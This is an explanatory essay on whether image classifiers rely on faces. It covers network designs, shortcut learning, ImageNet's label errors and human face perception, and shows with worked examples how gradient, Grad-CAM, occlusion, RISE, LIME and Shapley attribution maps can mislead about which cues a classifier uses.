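# Do faces and other human cues explain what image classifiers attend to?

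## Image classifiers, and why faces matter to people

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a list. A good classifier gives "basset" the highest score when shown a photograph of a basset hound. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on many examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. Programmers don't write into the network that a dog has a muzzle or four legs, so it is an open question which cues the scores depend on. A cue here means anything in a picture that carries information about its label, such as a face, an outline, fur, or the lawn behind the animal.

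People rely so heavily on faces that they readily assume an image classifier does too. Whether it does depends on the particular network and, more basically, on how networks compute scores from pixels.

### From pixels to scores

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image 224 pixels on a side, a common size for classifiers, contains about 150,000 numbers.

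For most of the 2010s, the standard design was the convolutional network. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces this design to studies of the cat's visual cortex. The first layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each filter's results, arranged in the same layout as the picture, form a feature map. The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max-pooling), which makes the pattern's exact position matter less. The next layer applies its own filters to the shrunken maps, and later layers repeat the process. Units deeper in the network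 therefore draw on larger areas of the picture and respond to more complicated patterns, progressing from edges to parts of objects and, in some cases, whole faces. The last layer has one unit per category, and each unit's activity is the score for its category.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dropped the sliding filters. Their vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and handles the patches the way a language model handles words. A picture H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, so 224 by 224 pixels and 16-pixel patches make 196. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector), adds a code for its position, and passes the whole sequence through layers of self-attention, an operation in which each patch's vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others. One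 extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch. It goes through the same layers, and its final state feeds the scoring layer. ("Attention" is the name of that weighting step. It implies nothing about looking.)

Each filter in a convolutional network covers only a small neighbourhood of the picture, so the network can combine an ear with a tail only after several layers. A vision transformer can do this in its first layer, but it has to learn nearly everything about the layout of pictures from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million pictures, and matched or beat them after training on 14 million to 300 million. Two classifiers can therefore reach the same accuracy in different ways, and a finding about the cues one uses may not hold for the other.

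Unlike the two designs as described so far, CLIP (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*) has no fixed list of categories. It pairs an image encoder (a convolutional network or a vision transformer) with a text encoder, and each outputs a vector. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Each training step took 32,768 pictures and their texts, and adjusted the weights so that each picture's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own text and away from the others. To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for each candidate label, by default "A photo of a" followed by the name, and CLIP picks the label whose sentence vector is closest to the picture's vector. The best version classified 76.2% of the pictures correctly on ImageNet, the standard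 test, matching a well-known convolutional network called ResNet-50 without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. The wording of the sentences matters because a label can be ambiguous. "Boxer" is a breed of dog in a collection of pet photographs, but without that context the text encoder could match it to an athlete.

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text, which researchers must then match to a category. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. A model asked an open question may reply with a phrase that isn't a category name, and it sometimes does so even when the prompt lists all 1,000 names. Some earlier studies counted such answers as errors, and others gave the model a short multiple-choice list, which makes the task too easy. Kisel and colleagues instead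 used a text encoder to assign each stray answer to the category with the most similar name. On 31,250 pictures, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is well behind current ones, scored 76.4% against ImageNet's original labels and 82.4% against labels the researchers had corrected by hand. The best conventional classifier in the comparison, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 90% against both sets. The correction presumably didn't raise its score because it had learned the original labels, including their mistakes.

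### What training rewards

A conventional classifier starts with more or less random weights. The training algorithm gives it a batch of labelled pictures and computes the loss, a number that is high when the correct labels get low scores. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Nobody specifies which part of a picture should produce the score.

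Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this formally for the case of two labels. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for anything else. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number ("how furry is it?"), scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful to degree ρ if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. Suppose half the pictures show dogs, and f is +1 for a furry picture and −1 for any other. If 90% of the dog pictures are furry and 10% of the others are, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose a second feature responds to a muzzle, and is +1 for 80% of the dogs and 20% of the rest. It comes to 0.6. In the simplest version of the loss, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and training pushes each weight upward at a rate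 equal to the feature's usefulness. So fur gets the stronger push. That a muzzle seems to people the more essential part of a dog appears nowhere in the formula. To Ilyas and colleagues, a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

Real networks have to find their features as well as weight them, and where several cues predict the same label, a network may depend on one and ignore the others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. Shape, the amount of white, and position would therefore have worked equally well for telling them apart. The network's answers depended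 on position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around.

Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape, which most people would say was the point of the exercise. The usual test, on held-back pictures from the same collection, would not have exposed the difference either. Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of rule a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. In their example from ordinary photographs, cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow", and some networks fail to recognise a cow at the beach. They add that a convolutional network could not have learned the shortcut with the stars and moons, because its filters treat all positions alike. A network's design, as well as its data, therefore affects which of the available cues it uses.

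A dog's face predicts the label "dog", so training rewards a network for responding to it. Training also rewards responses to the coat, the ears, the outline of the body and perhaps the leash for the same reason, so we can't tell from training alone which of these features the network's score depends on.

### The pictures in ImageNet

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual form of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training pictures, with between 732 and 1,300 in each category. The organisers gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each one contained the object in question. Each picture has one label, even if it shows several things. ImageNet has been the standard test since 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network,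 far outdid all earlier methods on it.

Animals take up a large share of the categories. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, counted 398, of which 269 are wild animals, 127 are domestic breeds and two are extinct (the trilobite and the triceratops). Dogs alone account for 120, because the organisers swapped in 90 breeds in 2012 to test fine distinctions. People get three categories, according to Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. (Human faces do turn up in many pictures of other things.)

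ImageNet has no label for "face" or for plain "dog". If a network trained only on ImageNet responds to faces, it is because faces helped with some other label. With dogs, the network has to tell breeds apart, such as a basset from a rottweiler. Both have two eyes above a nose, so that arrangement doesn't distinguish them. The shape of the muzzle may well help, but so may coat colour, ear length or build. Saying that the network recognises dogs by their faces therefore describes a somewhat different task from the one it was trained to do.

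The labels are less reliable than they once seemed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures and found five mistakes. Luccioni and Rolnick had specialists in each group of animals check the wildlife pictures, and the specialists found that 12.3% were mislabelled. Most of the difference is probably due to who did the checking. The worst case is the black-footed ferret, an endangered, nocturnal animal. Only two of its 50 validation pictures were correct, and almost all the others showed pet ferrets inside people's houses. If the training pictures, which came from the same process, have the same fault, then the inside of a house is a useful feature for "black-footed ferret", and training rewards the network for responding to it.

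### Faces in human vision

People respond quite differently to the same pictures and are especially quick to look at faces. In one kind of experiment, participants see two images side by side and have to look at the one from a given category as fast as possible. When the target is a face, their eyes can start to move after as little as 100 milliseconds, sooner than for objects or animals, according to *Quick, eyes!*, a paper on which parts of a face produce this effect. The effect is milder in ordinary scenes. Borovska and de Haas (2023), in *Faces in scenes attract rapid saccades*, reanalysed recordings of 101 people who looked freely at 700 scenes for three seconds each. Eye movements that landed on a face were faster than those that landed on an object, even after accounting for size, distance and contrast. People also paused for less time before moving their eyes to a face, but only when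 the movement was small, came early and continued in the same direction as the previous one. They also look at faces for longer than at other things.

Several areas of the brain are face-selective, meaning that they respond more to intact faces than to scrambled faces or other objects. *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition* explains that a single neuron is customarily called face-selective if it responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to any other category. The best known face-selective area is the fusiform face area, named in 1997. Other areas respond selectively to places, bodies and written words. Researchers still disagree about why the fusiform area responds to faces as it does, a dispute that *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes. Some think the response is specific to faces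 and largely inherited, while others attribute it to expertise, since most people have looked at faces every day since birth. The dispute matters little here because adults have the response when they look at photographs of faces, whichever explanation is right.

The response can also occur when there is no face. Seeing a face in an object such as an electrical outlet is called pareidolia. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, studied it in 44 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw six pictures a second. Every sixth picture showed a human face or a face-like object, and the rest showed ordinary objects. A brain signal that recurred exactly once a second therefore showed that the tissue near an electrode responded differently to every sixth picture. Of the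 recording sites that distinguished face-like objects from ordinary ones, 89% also distinguished human faces, though the response to face-like objects was much weaker.

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalyzed magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people. The brain's response to face-like objects was most similar to its response to real faces 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It was most similar to the response to ordinary objects later, at 255 milliseconds, and overall it was closer to that response than to the response to faces. This is consistent with people seeing a face in an outlet while still recognizing it as an outlet.

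People show some of the same preference for faces when they look at dogs. In *Dog Experts' Brains Distinguish Socially Relevant Body Postures*, participants viewed photographs of pairs of dogs for two and a half seconds each. When the dogs faced each other, the 11 participants without special knowledge of dogs spent an average of 1,096 milliseconds looking at the heads and 337 at the bodies. When the dogs faced away, these participants divided their time almost equally, with 597 milliseconds on the heads and 534 on the bodies, while the 12 dog experts spent longer on the bodies. *Viewing heterospecific facial expressions* reports that in close-ups of dog faces, 63% to 67% of the points where people's eyes rested were on the eyes, nose and mouth, compared with 90% or more for human faces. Much of the remainder was on the dogs' ears and fur.

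### A heatmap on a dog

For example, a classifier might give "basset" its highest score for a photograph of a basset on a lawn. A second program then uses one of several methods to estimate how much each part of the photograph contributed to that score, and colours the photograph accordingly. The resulting heatmap, called an attribution map, is brightest on the dog's face. A viewer who also looked at the face first concludes that the network recognises dogs by their faces.

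The classifier may be responding to the face, but the bright patch also covers the tops of the long ears and the short coat around the eyes. Either of these might distinguish a basset from the other 119 breeds, and we cannot tell from the colours alone how covering the face would affect the score.

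## What it means to say that a classifier attends to a face

Someone who sees the bright patch on the basset will usually say that the classifier "attends to" or "looks at" the dog's face. That could mean any of the following, and some of these can be true while others are false:

- Inside a vision transformer, the attention weights on the patches that cover the face are high.
- An attribution map is bright there.
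- The face is encoded, meaning that someone could tell from the network's internal activity that the picture contains one.
- The face is used, meaning that changing it, alone or together with other cues, changes the output.
- The face is needed, meaning that removing it alone makes the classifier fail.
- The face is enough, meaning that the classifier still gives the right label when only the face is left.
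- The classifier uses the face as a face, and not as a patch of short fur or a few dark spots.

None of these is what attention means in a person.

### Attention in people and in transformers

Human attention selects some things over others, and it shifts from one thing to another. *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation* distinguishes overt attention, in which a person turns their eyes towards an object, from covert attention, in which they concentrate on something off to the side without moving their eyes. Attention also depends on a person's goals. Someone looking for a lost leash will search a photograph of a dog differently from someone trying to name the breed.

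Most classifiers have nothing like eye movement. They take in the whole picture at once, run their calculations from the first layer to the last, and return the scores. An exception is the "hard-attention" classifier described in *EVA* (2026), which takes a series of glimpses at parts of the picture and learns where to place them only from how well it classifies. Asking which part came first makes sense for that kind of model, but not for a standard convolutional network or vision transformer. Fixation maps, which show where people's eyes rested, can hide this difference. *Infinite Gaze Generation for Videos with Autoregressive Diffusion* (2026) points out that maps of this general kind leave out the order and timing of eye movements. As a result, a still heatmap from a person and one from a network look more alike than the processes that produced them.

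The attention weights in a transformer come from a formula. For each patch, the network computes three vectors, called the query q, the key k and the value v. The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all patches. Patch i then receives the mixture Σ_j a(i, j) v_j. The weight is high when the query of one patch matches the key of the other.

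*Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) argues that the main effect of this arithmetic is to group patches that resemble each other. The researchers also tested the networks on pictures with one odd item, such as a single shape in a different colour, which people notice almost immediately. The attention modules generally gave higher values to the other items or to the background. But a patch can also pick up useful context from patches unlike itself, as Pan, Philip and colleagues note in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024). They found that in many vision transformers it is the early layers that favour similar patches.

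Even a high attention weight on the face wouldn't show that the score depends on the face. The weight multiplies a value vector, and later layers may not use what that vector contains. By the middle of the network, the vector at the face's position also contains information from the rest of the image.

A transformer repeats the operation many times in each layer, in parallel units called heads, so researchers must also choose which weights to look at. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers extracted the weights from 28 heads in each of the 28 layers of a model called Molmo, which gave them 784 candidate maps. They then chose the head that best matched people's eye movements and checked the choice on pictures they had held back. That suited their purpose, but someone hoping to find a map that is bright on the face could search all 784 for one.

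An attribution map is a different thing, since it starts from the classifier's output. (The methods for making one vary in reliability, which is the subject of the next section.)

### Encoded and used

Researchers usually test whether a network encodes faces by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input and predicts whether the picture contained a face. If the probe does well on new pictures, the network's activity contains information about whether a face was present.

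Even the raw pixels encode the face, in the sense that a good enough face detector can find it in them, so encoding a face is a weak requirement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of networks, notes that a probe can detect information that remains from earlier processing but that later parts of the network don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed something similar in language models, where probes reliably recovered a grammatical property from the models' activity even when the models could not use that property for their task.

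A successful probe may also have detected something other than what its makers intended. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for whether a statement is true that seem to have learned a different property, which correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere. Similarly, a face probe trained on portraits and landscapes could be detecting skin tones instead of faces.

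So a probe cannot establish use. For that, someone has to change the face and see what happens to the output.

### Needed and enough

Removing a cue and keeping only that cue are different experiments, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives a definition for each. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for picture x, and let S be some region of it. Write f_S(x) for the average score when S stays as it is and random material replaces everything else, f_rest(x) for the average when random material replaces only S, and f_0 for the average when it replaces the whole picture. For a small tolerance ε,

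- S is enough if |f(x) − f_S(x)| ≤ ε,
- S is needed if |f_rest(x) − f_0| ≤ ε.

This sense of "needed" is strict because, without S, the score has to fall all the way to what the classifier would give with no information about the picture.

The researchers trained a network to classify whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, which it did with about 94% accuracy. The mouth was enough for this classification, since the network still classified the face as smiling when they kept the mouth and had a generative model redraw the rest. But the mouth alone wasn't necessary. When they kept everything else and had the generative model redraw the mouth, it consistently drew another smile because the eyes and dimples implied one, and the classification stayed the same. The region needed for the classification included the eyes and dimples as well as the mouth.

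The altered image still contained a smile, though not the original one. A grey box over the mouth might have given a different result. Whether a region is "needed" therefore always depends on what replaces it, as the paper acknowledges.

In brain scans with several haemorrhages, a region that was enough for the network's diagnosis contained one or two of them, never all. The region that was needed for the diagnosis included at least part of every haemorrhage. The researchers also tested several standard attribution methods on both tasks. Many of the resulting maps highlighted regions that were enough, but none highlighted regions that were needed. If that holds for dogs, a map that highlights the face is at best evidence that the face is enough for the classification.

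### A dog with three cues

A made-up classifier shows how far these ideas can come apart. Suppose it responds to only three cues, the face F, the fur U and the background B, each of which is 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. Its score is

3 · max(F, U) + B,

and the label is "dog" when the score is above 2. Either the face or the fur earns three points, but both together earn no more than one of them. With everything visible, the score is 4.

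The face is not needed, since hiding it leaves the score at 4 because the fur adds the same three points. The face is enough by itself, since it scores 3, which still counts as a dog. The classifier also uses the face, as shown when the fur is already hidden and hiding the face as well lowers the score from 4 to 1. An experimenter who covered only the faces would wrongly conclude that they made no difference to this classifier.

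Shapley values are a popular way of dividing up the credit. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players. Start with everything hidden, reveal the cues one at a time, and write down how much the score rises at each step. The rise depends on what is already visible, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, the Shapley value of cue j is

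φ_j = (1/p!) · Σ_π [V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S)],

where p is the number of cues, π runs over all the orders, S is the set of cues revealed before j in that order, and V is the score with only those cues visible. Three cues have six orders:

| Order of revealing | Face adds | Fur adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, fur, background | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Face, background, fur | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur, face, background | 0 | 3 | 1 |
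| Fur, background, face | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Background, face, fur | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Background, fur, face | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The face gets 1.5 of the 4 points. This figure is the average of two quantities and equals neither of them. The classifier would lose no points if the face were covered, and it gets 3 points from the face alone.

Other classifiers can produce exactly the same credits. Here are two, next to the original:

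| Score | Shapley value of the face | Score with the face hidden | Score with only the face | Needed? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 · max(F, U) + B | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 · F + 1.5 · U + B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | No | No |
| 3 · min(F, U) + B | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |

All three score 4 on the full photograph and have the same Shapley value for every cue, so maps of those values would look identical. To tell them apart, you have to hide some of the cues.

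Zheng and Raskutti (2026) point out in *MinShap* that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even though it adds nothing once all the others are known. They suggest taking the smallest contribution instead of the average. In the original dog classifier, this gives 0 for the face, 0 for the fur and 1 for the background. These values correctly identify the background as the only cue that adds something to the score that no other cue supplies, but they would be a very poor explanation of why this picture got the label "dog", since the background never changes the label.

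No single number per cue can answer both questions. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) prefer to report directly which sets of cues are enough and how much of the outcome those sets account for. They quote an earlier complaint that, with Shapley values, "developers rely on their own mental model of what the values represent".

The example also treats the face as a single feature. In a photograph, hiding the face hides two eyes and a nose (dark spots on a lighter ground), some short fur, part of the head's outline, and the arrangement of all these. If the score drops, any of them could be responsible. A classifier uses the face as a face if the arrangement matters, so that the same parts would not work as well when jumbled. Researchers test this with scrambled faces, which come up again with the experiments on face-like objects. All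 breeds share the same arrangement, so a classifier trained to tell breeds apart may not use it.

### The argument from equal accuracy

People seldom spell out why they think a classifier recognises dogs by their faces. The reasoning probably goes something like this:

1. People know dogs by their faces.
2. The classifier does as well as people.
3. Systems that do equally well use the same cues.
4. The attribution map is bright on the face.
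5. So the classifier knows dogs by their faces.

The conclusion already follows from the first three premises. The map just looks like confirmation.

Premise 1 is true if it means that seeing a dog's face is usually enough for people to recognise a dog, but false if it means that they need to see the face, since most people can recognise a dog from behind. Evidence that people look at faces first, or for longer, doesn't show which cues they need.

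Whether premise 2 holds depends on the test. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a network to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline or only open ones, with stray lines added as distractors. The network got 99.95% right on new pictures of the same kind, and people got 88.39%. When the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network did little better than guessing. People still got 90.52% right when the lines were white instead of black.

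The argument depends on premise 3, which is false as stated. A classifier that scores 3F + B does not use the fur, and one that scores 3U + B does not use the face. Yet they give identical scores, and so have identical accuracy, on any collection of photographs in which every dog's face and fur are both visible.

In the outline experiment, Funke and colleagues trained a second network that could only combine information within patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow an outline all the way round. It still reached close to 90% accuracy. Open outlines often had a loose end on a short edge, while the distractors had no short edges, and the second network seems to have relied on this difference. The first network apparently didn't depend on it, because it did well on some altered pictures where the second one failed. So there were at least two ways of doing the task besides the one people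 are thought to use, and the researchers never determined what the first network was doing.

Different responses also don't prove that a classifier and a person go by different cues, because the test itself may cause the difference. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge under particular conditions. A baby drops toys as though it knew nothing about gravity, but it stares longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, so its clumsiness was hiding what it knew.

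Firestone gives the example of noise patterns that a network confidently labels "crossword puzzle". Nobody would describe them that way unprompted. But the network has to choose from a fixed list, and when people had to choose from a short list of labels, they chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

Another example concerns how small a piece of a photograph can get before it becomes unrecognisable. People's recognition drops sharply at a certain point, by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Computer vision systems showed a drop of only 0.14 on the same pieces. However, the experimenters had chosen those pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues let a network select its own pieces, its drop was 0.99. Both the network and people therefore depend on small, critical details, but the details are different, and that difference is what matters for the question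 about dogs.

Firestone thought convolutional networks had a real weakness in judging whether two shapes are the same, because one of them did not perform reliably above chance on a problem of this kind even after a million training examples. Funke and colleagues then took a larger network that had already been trained on ImageNet and trained it on 28,000 pictures, and it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the same test. Likewise, whether a classifier succeeds or fails at recognizing dogs with their faces hidden, the result applies only to that network and that way of hiding faces.

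Without premise 3, the map in premise 4 can't support the conclusion by itself, because the three made-up classifiers have maps that are equally bright on the face but use the face differently. The face is sufficient for one classifier's output, necessary for another's, and neither for the third's.

### Whether shared pictures lead to shared cues

A weaker version of premise 3 is more plausible. People and classifiers may well learn some of the same cues for recognizing dogs. Both learn from a world in which dogs have faces, and photographers like to have the dog facing the camera, so a face is a good predictor of a dog for both.

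Two studies provide evidence for this kind of convergence. Firestone describes an experiment in which researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and altered a picture of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog. The altered picture looked like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly. *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* reports that transformers trained without labels can help explain how people group the parts of a picture into objects.

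Some overlap is therefore likely, but we can't predict exactly what it will be, because training also rewards using the fur and ears. The tasks also differ, since people look at a dog's face for many reasons besides naming its breed, such as judging whether it is about to bite.

Firestone's best example of training making networks more like people concerns shape and texture. Many convolutional networks classified images by texture where people go by shape, but they switched to shape after researchers trained them on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the correct label. The networks could evidently learn to use shape, but they had come to rely on texture when first trained on ordinary photographs, even though shape was available in those too.

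## Methods that show which parts of a picture affect the output

Researchers use attribution maps to find out which of the available cues a network uses. Some methods of making these maps calculate each part's contribution to the score from the network's arithmetic. Others cover parts of the picture and record how the score changes. The two kinds of method measure different quantities, so they can produce different maps of the same photograph for the same classifier.

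### Gradients

The simplest map shows how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score for "basset" were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(x) = w · x + b, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A real network is more complicated, but close to any given picture x₀ it behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with weights

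w = ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x₀.

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in each of the picture's 150,000 numbers would affect the output. The procedure that computes weight changes during training can compute it for all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute gradient among its three colour values.

A gradient describes only tiny changes, and that can make the map wrong about large ones. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input,

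f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

Suppose x measures how clearly a dog's face shows in a picture. The classifier's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, because making the face slightly clearer doesn't change the output. A gradient map would be dark on the face, even though removing the face would reduce the output to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to fade the picture in from a blank one (the baseline) and add up the gradients along the way. If x is the picture and x′ the baseline, pixel i gets

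IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the amount by which the output rose. More generally, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

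For pictures, the baseline is usually black. A pixel that is black in the photograph matches the baseline, so x_i − x′_i is zero and the pixel gets no credit, even if it affects the network's output. This is a problem for faces. Many dogs, for example, have dark eyes and a nearly black nose, which may get little credit for the same reason.

Completeness also does not determine how to divide the credit between cues. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two cues. If both cues are 0 in the baseline, and x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3 in the picture, integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit because it is the smaller cue at every step between the baseline and the picture. Shapley values, which also satisfy completeness, give each cue half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

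### Grad-CAM

The smooth, glowing patches in many published heatmaps come from a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where units respond to things like parts of objects but still have a position in the picture. Let A^k be the k-th feature map and y the score for the chosen label. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of y at each of the Z positions in A^k and averages them, which gives one weight per feature map:

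α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij.

It then adds up the feature maps using these weights, and sets anything negative to zero:

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid. A¹ responds to dogs' muzzles and has a 4 at the top left. A² responds to cats' whiskers and has a 2 at the bottom right. For the label "basset", the weights are 0.5 for A¹ and −1 for A².

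| Position | A¹ | A² | 0.5 · A¹ − 1 · A² | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The bottom right counted against "basset" as strongly as the top left counted for it, but on the finished map it looks the same as the two corners that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values on purpose, because those positions probably belong to other objects and keeping them made the maps worse at locating the labelled object. Dropping them is reasonable if the aim is to find the dog, but in this example it removes half the evidence about what the score depends on.

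Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the last feature maps in some common networks, such as ResNet-50, are only 7 by 7, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. A dog's head might fill nine cells, but an eye usually fills only a fraction of one, so the map can single out the head but not the eyes. This is easy to overlook because the software smooths the grid as it enlarges it to fit the photograph, and the resulting blob may happen to peak on an eye.

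Selvaraju and colleagues noted that their map for "tiger cat" covered the cat but was too coarse to suggest why the network had chosen that particular kind of cat. When they multiplied it by a pixel-level map from another method, guided backpropagation, the stripes, pointed ears and eyes stood out.

The averaging step causes a more serious problem. In the example, the weight of 0.5 for A¹ is the average of four gradients. These could be 2 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, or 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. In the second case, a small change at the top left would not affect the score, but the map would still be bright there.

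Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found that these methods can highlight parts of a picture that cannot affect the output, even in a realistic network. They permanently set some of the network's weights to zero so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, could not influence the output. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of the validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the blind strip. They then gave it pictures containing two objects of the same category, one of them inside the strip. On a scale from 0 (nothing highlighted in the strip) to 100 (nothing highlighted outside it), Grad-CAM averaged about 22, and six of its variants averaged between 18 and 56. Only HiResCAM, which multiplies each position's activity by its own gradient instead of an average gradient, scored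 0.

### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered one portion of the picture at a time and recorded the classifier's output. The value for position p is

drop(p) = f(x) − f(x with the patch at p).

With a patch 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time, a 224-pixel picture takes 441 runs of the classifier.

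Each value in the map comes from an actual experiment, which makes the map easy to interpret, but each experiment covers only one part of the picture. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, shows this drawback in a classifier that had learned to recognise cats by a watermark in the corner of the picture. Covering the corner with a large box changed the classifier's answer, but with smaller boxes the map no longer highlighted the corner, because part of the watermark was always visible.

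Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many places at once, at random. Their program makes a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is on or off with equal probability, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture, and shifts it by a random amount. It then darkens the parts of the picture where the grid is off and runs the classifier. It does this 4,000 to 8,000 times. The value for a pixel λ is the average score of the masked pictures in which that pixel stayed visible:

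S(λ) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1] ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ),

where M is a mask, N is the number of masks and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The cells are again 32 pixels wide, so RISE cannot pick out an eye either. It can still be informative. A ResNet-50 had detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" was bright on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training pictures contained few black sheep.

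LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, goes a step further and fits a simple model to the results. First, a program divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels. LIME then greys out random sets of them and runs the classifier on each altered picture. Finally, it looks for a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ that predicts the classifier's scores from the list z′ of which superpixels were visible (1) or grey (0). It chooses the weights that minimise

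Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is an altered picture and π(z) is larger for pictures closer to the original. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result readable. The linear model is called a local surrogate, because it stands in for the classifier near this one picture.

The first step, dividing the picture into superpixels, determines which regions can receive credit, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains. A superpixel that contains both an ear and some lawn gets a single weight. Some cues don't correspond to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a behavior that no set of visible and hidden patches could explain.

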